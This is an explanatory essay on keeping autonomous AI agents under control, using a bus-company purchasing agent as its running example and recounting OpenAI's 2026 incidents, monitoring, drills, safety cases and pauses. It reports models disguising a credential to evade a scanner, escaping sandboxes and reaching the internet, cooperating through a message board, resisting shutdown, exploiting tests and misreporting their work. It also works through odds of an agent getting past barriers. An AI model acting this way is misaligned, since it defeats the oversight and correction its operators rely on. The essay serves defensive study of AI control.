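Approving actions one by one also works poorly with a persistent agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When a scanner blocked an action containing a login credential, the model disguised the credential and tried again, openly saying that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. If the bus company requires approval for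 orders above £1,000, the parts agent might learn that small orders arrive sooner and split a £9,000 purchase into ten orders of £900.

The company therefore also needs the purchasing system to enforce limits on the totals, such as £20,000 a day and 20 orders an hour. These limits make the worst loss easy to calculate, although they don't catch the split purchase. If the manager reviews the orders every weekday morning, the agent can waste about £20,000 between one review and the next, or £60,000 between Friday's review and Monday's. Lowering the limit to £2,000 a day at weekends cuts the larger figure to £24,000 without adding a weekend review.

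### Monitoring and revocation

Sherlock suggests sending an agent's requests through a gateway, where other software can look for bursts of activity, unusually large data transfers and repeated denied requests. Denied requests are particularly informative about the parts agent because it already has the permissions its job requires and should seldom ask for others. Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, aims to provide similar monitoring at the hardware level and to quarantine agents that exceed their limits.

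The records should also come from outside the agent. The Eurasia Review piece argues that a model's account cannot establish that its behaviour was authorised or that an intervention worked. It proposes using records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, and protecting those records so the AI can't alter them. For the parts agent, the suppliers' order confirmations are a good check, because the agent can't edit them.

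A developer can also monitor a model's internal activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect this activity as the model produces each piece of text, then pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity in question.

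The system did better than that in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face, and its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape. The September result is better evidence because OpenAI already knew what kind of attack to expect in the replay. But even in 18 minutes, the parts agent could send six orders at a rate of 20 an hour before anyone looked.

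Once the manager notices something wrong, it would be safer to revoke the agent's access before sending it a message to stop, so that the purchasing system and the suppliers' websites refuse its requests. The agent may go on producing text, but it can't order anything, however it interprets the message.

Revocation can fail too. Some services accept a credential without checking whether anyone has cancelled it, so a cancelled one that was issued for an hour may keep working until it expires. The agent may also have given part of its job to another agent, or left orders in a queue for a different program to send. The Eurasia Review piece therefore requires revocation to reach every delegated process and queued job. The company can't do this if it has lost track of its agents, and Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises making an inventory of them first.

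OpenAI can now halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of a command, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The 35 seconds are counted from the command. In July the company took more than five hours after the decisive alert to begin stopping the agents, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

### A safe state and a way to carry on

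If the company cuts off the parts agent in the middle of an order, the supplier might be left with an order that the company has no record of, and the workshop would order the part again. Engineers therefore need to design a safe state rather than just cut the power. In that state, new orders wait in a queue, deliveries already on their way continue, and staff can see everything the agent has ordered. The company might also keep a standing order for a fixed quantity of brake pads, since running out would create a hazard or stop the service.

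This state is safe only for a few days, so somebody has to be able to order parts without the agent. A clerk could do it with the last stock list and the suppliers' phone numbers, if she has practised. The Eurasia Review piece recommends that operators rehearse essential work without the AI so that they never become too dependent on it to withdraw its authority. Without such practice, a manager who sees suspicious orders on Friday may let the agent continue because he needs the buses on Monday.

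The same preparation helps if the AI service becomes unavailable for some other reason. A Royal Australian Air Force article describes how a sudden restriction on advanced AI models exposed Australia's dependence on systems controlled from abroad. Commercial models also refused to help when Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in. The SANS Institute suggests that organisations check whether they could quickly switch to a model they control if their usual provider refused to help during an attack.

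### The stand-down drill

A company can install all of these safeguards and still be wrong about whether they work. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stand down and then checks that it can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. It also recommends giving agents no access until the organisation is sure that they will obey an order to stop. Drills cannot provide that certainty, but they can establish whether an agent is still able to act, which matters more.

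For the parts agent, a drill might go like this:

1. Staff connect the agent to test versions of the suppliers' websites and give it an urgent job, such as finding a part without which 30 buses cannot run.
2. Halfway through, while one order is waiting in a queue and another is waiting for approval, the manager tells the agent to stop and revokes its access.
3. Testers try the agent's old credentials on every system it could reach.
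4. They look for programs, scheduled jobs and queued orders that are still active, and keep watching long enough for any timer to run out.
5. The clerk takes over and orders the urgent part.

The urgency is deliberate, because models in shutdown tests often gave unfinished work as a reason to continue. The Eurasia Review piece also recommends tests in which an agent can finish its task only by exceeding its permissions. An agent that does so fails the test, regardless of what it produces.

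Homeland Security Newswire says drills must include agents working as a team, citing the message board on which OpenAI's supposedly separate agents cooperated in July. Suppose the bus company has one agent that forecasts which parts it will need, another that orders them and a third that emails suppliers about late deliveries. The manager stops the ordering agent. The forecasting agent finds that nobody is ordering brake pads and tells the third agent, which orders them by email. Each agent has stayed within its permissions and none has disobeyed, yet the company is still buying parts. A drill on the ordering agent alone would not have revealed this, so staff should stop one agent while the others keep running, and then stop all of them at once.

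The table shows what would count as a pass, using the Eurasia Review piece's demand for independent records and measured times.

| Question | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent lost its access? | Every system refuses its old credentials | The agent replies that it has stopped |
| Has its work ended? | No supplier receives another order, and no delegated or queued job remains active | The control screen displays "suspended" |
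| Did it end soon enough? | The slowest drill met the deadline | The average drill met the deadline |
| Is the company in a safe state? | The list of open orders matches the suppliers' records | Nothing crashed |
| Can the work continue? | The clerk orders the urgent part that day | The company has a written plan |

An average can hide a dangerous delay. If nine revocation drills take 20 seconds each and the tenth takes 40 minutes, the average is a little over four minutes. A company with a ten-minute deadline would pass on the average, even though one of the ten revocations finished 30 minutes late.

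Twenty successful drills would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent, if failures happened at random. But many faults aren't random. If the company has forgotten a server, revocation will fail there every time, and one drill that checks the server will find the fault. Drills are therefore better at finding faults in the company's arrangements than at predicting rare choices by the agent. They also cover only the places that testers think to check. The Eurasia Review piece would require a reassessment whenever the organisation changes the model, its tools, its permissions or the way agents delegate work.

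### Why layers may protect less than they seem to

Engineers usually combine several barriers in case one fails. Suppose the bus company has three (the agent's permissions, the spending limit and the monitoring) and each fails once in 100 times. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator's password. The probability that all three fail together is then about 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, roughly 500 times what it would be if their failures were independent. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Even when this fraction is small, shared causes can account for most joint failures.

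If the barriers failed independently, adding a fourth would improve the figure to one in 100 million. But the stolen password would disable the new barrier too, so the figure stays at about one in 2,000. Halving the shared fraction would improve it to one in 4,000, so the company might do better to give each barrier a different administrator than to buy another barrier.

A capable agent can itself be the shared cause of failure in barriers that may have no password, software or staff in common, because it can keep looking for a way through each one. If a barrier stops 99 of every 100 different attempts and the agent makes 100, its chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If it can work on three such barriers in turn, with 100 attempts at each, its chance of passing all three is about 25 per cent. With 300 attempts at each, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

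After the September escape, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of its own research systems, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The company had already cut most of the connections a model might use to reach the internet, leaving a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. The attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents that should have been out of reach.

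OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. The word "trivially" limits this assurance. Still, it suggests that the monitoring worked in some cases where containment had failed, which is why engineers add a separate layer.

Monitoring is most useful when it stops an agent for trying to get through a barrier, even if the attempt fails. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alert that ends the run. The agent then gets through one barrier before an alert about once in six times, and through three such barriers about once in 216, however many attempts it makes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wants companies to record a misalignment incident as soon as a model attempts something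 forbidden, even if a barrier prevents it. This arithmetic is a reason to do so, because a company that ignores failed attempts gives the agent as many tries as it needs.

The monitor may also share weaknesses with the agent. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the company builds the monitor and the agent from the same model, a disguise that fools one may well fool the other. Outsiders have already found gaps in the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that researchers from METR and Redwood, working at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

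### Safety cases

A company with several imperfect layers has to decide whether they are good enough together. Safety-critical industries often do this with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers commonly divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. One piece of the case for the parts agent might be:

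- Claim: once the manager revokes the agent's access, the company will buy no more than £1,000 of parts that nobody has approved.
- Argument: every order goes through the purchasing system, which checks the agent's credential each time, and the queue never holds more than £1,000 of unapproved orders.
- Evidence: the system's settings, the results of ten drills and the suppliers' records.

Writing the argument down helps a critic find gaps that would be harder to spot in a list of passed tests. She might ask whether every order goes through the purchasing system and discover that another agent can order by email. The drill results would still be accurate, but they would no longer support the claim.

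The safety argument has become harder to make for frontier AI, the most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers could argue that their current models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, they would have to argue that safeguards were effective or that the model would not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, so it could no longer argue that they were too weak to be dangerous in that area. An argument based on safeguards has to account for causes that could make several of them fail together, and nobody can yet prove how a trained model will behave.

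On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their tests during this kind of training. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that such cases would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new AI abilities add complexity.

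The proposed guidelines cover much more than the final document. The Indian Express lists checks on training data, penalties for models that exploit their tests, and attacks on every service a model could touch. Developers would also track how often models recognise that someone is testing them, and store transcripts where nobody can later edit them. If a high-priority alert went unanswered for too long, the run would pause automatically.

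IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. The company also said its models and safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage of development or deployment.

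The developer has a conflict of interest because it writes the safety case, employs the people who approve it and loses money if they reject it. AECL and Boeing also judged their own designs safe. thezvi welcomes the vetoes but would also give them to the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. He doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about arguments that list risks, because they can omit the one that matters.

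A developer has to write much of its own safety case, since it knows the system best. The operator of a British offshore oil platform also prepares its own, but it may not operate the platform until a regulator has accepted the safety case. The weakness of OpenAI's proposal is therefore less who writes the document than who can reject it. The METR and Redwood review brought in outsiders, but it was a pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. AI companies worry that evaluators might take secrets to competitors, which is a fair reason to restrict publication but not to deny a trusted outsider the power to stop a run.

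OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could make their safety cases easier to compare, although it would be meant to hold its own founders to a standard. Florida's attorney general has gone further, asking a court to halt development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards.

The word "acceptably" also leaves room for disagreement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on severe harm and leaves smaller harms to other safeguards. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below that level, so a safety case about severe harm alone could be sound and still permit another such break-in. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks developers should train models this way only if they can guarantee not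 to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. He argues that any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the developers' problem. The more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has informed about unauthorised activity linked to its agents would have good reason to agree with him.

### The pauses of 2026

A safety case is useful only if a company will stop when it can't make one. Companies had made similar promises before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, and such policies often include conditions for halting development. OpenAI did stop several times in 2026.

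| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Internal use of its long-running model | The model had worked around its restrictions | Limited access restored with new monitoring |
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in | Runs resumed one by one, though many involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August |
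| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | The break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | The two-week pause ended, but the largest run was still on hold on 18 August |
| 20 September | Training of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |

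The earliest pause shows that a developer can apply the lesson of an incident too narrowly. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards for employees who used the long-running model, restored access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the day its staff linked the company's own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from a research evaluation with different safeguards, so it doesn't contradict the account. But OpenAI was still relying on a sandbox elsewhere after learning that a persistent model would look for ways out of one.

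The September pause led OpenAI to start training its frontier models without live internet access, which it intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online. OpenAI had previously tried to control how models used this access. Removing it is similar to using hardware interlocks on older machines.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests, not because of an escape. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base.

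The decision is encouraging, but it wasn't a hard test of the company's willingness to stop. Chief executive Sam Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem. A better test would be a model that was excellent for customers but that nobody could show was safe.

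Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new advanced models, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, by six weeks. The company told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incidents, so OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence of a developer stopping because its safeguards had fallen short.

### The cost in speed and usefulness

The precautions are a fairly small burden for the bus company. Suppose the agent saves seven hours of clerical work a day. Approvals take half an hour, the morning review takes 15 minutes, and a monthly practice day averages about 20 minutes per working day. Together they take a little over an hour, so the company keeps roughly 85 per cent of the time saved. It also has to pay for the gateway and the drills, but it loses little by waiting an hour for someone to approve a windscreen.

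Speed matters more in other jobs. An agent that defends a network may need to disconnect a computer within seconds, before anyone can approve it. The company would have to authorise that action in advance, and could make it safer by allowing only temporary disconnections that staff can reverse.

Frontier developers spend much more on safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the models it monitors, and says that moving research to more secure systems has caused great cost and delay. It also used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that attacked its own defences. Models trained without internet access cannot practise on live websites. Safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI deliberately made its first monitor for its long-running model cautious, then adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

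A developer has to weigh these costs against those of another break-in, some of which would fall on other companies. If it counts only its own losses, it will tend to spend too little. It has another reason to resume early if it fears that a competitor will overtake it during a pause.

OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. On about 1 December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models, which OpenAI finds harder as they become more capable. Altman and Brockman also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control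 if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

Common standards would reduce the penalty for being careful, but only if developers could tell when a competitor had reached the agreed level. OpenAI suggests measuring that level mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
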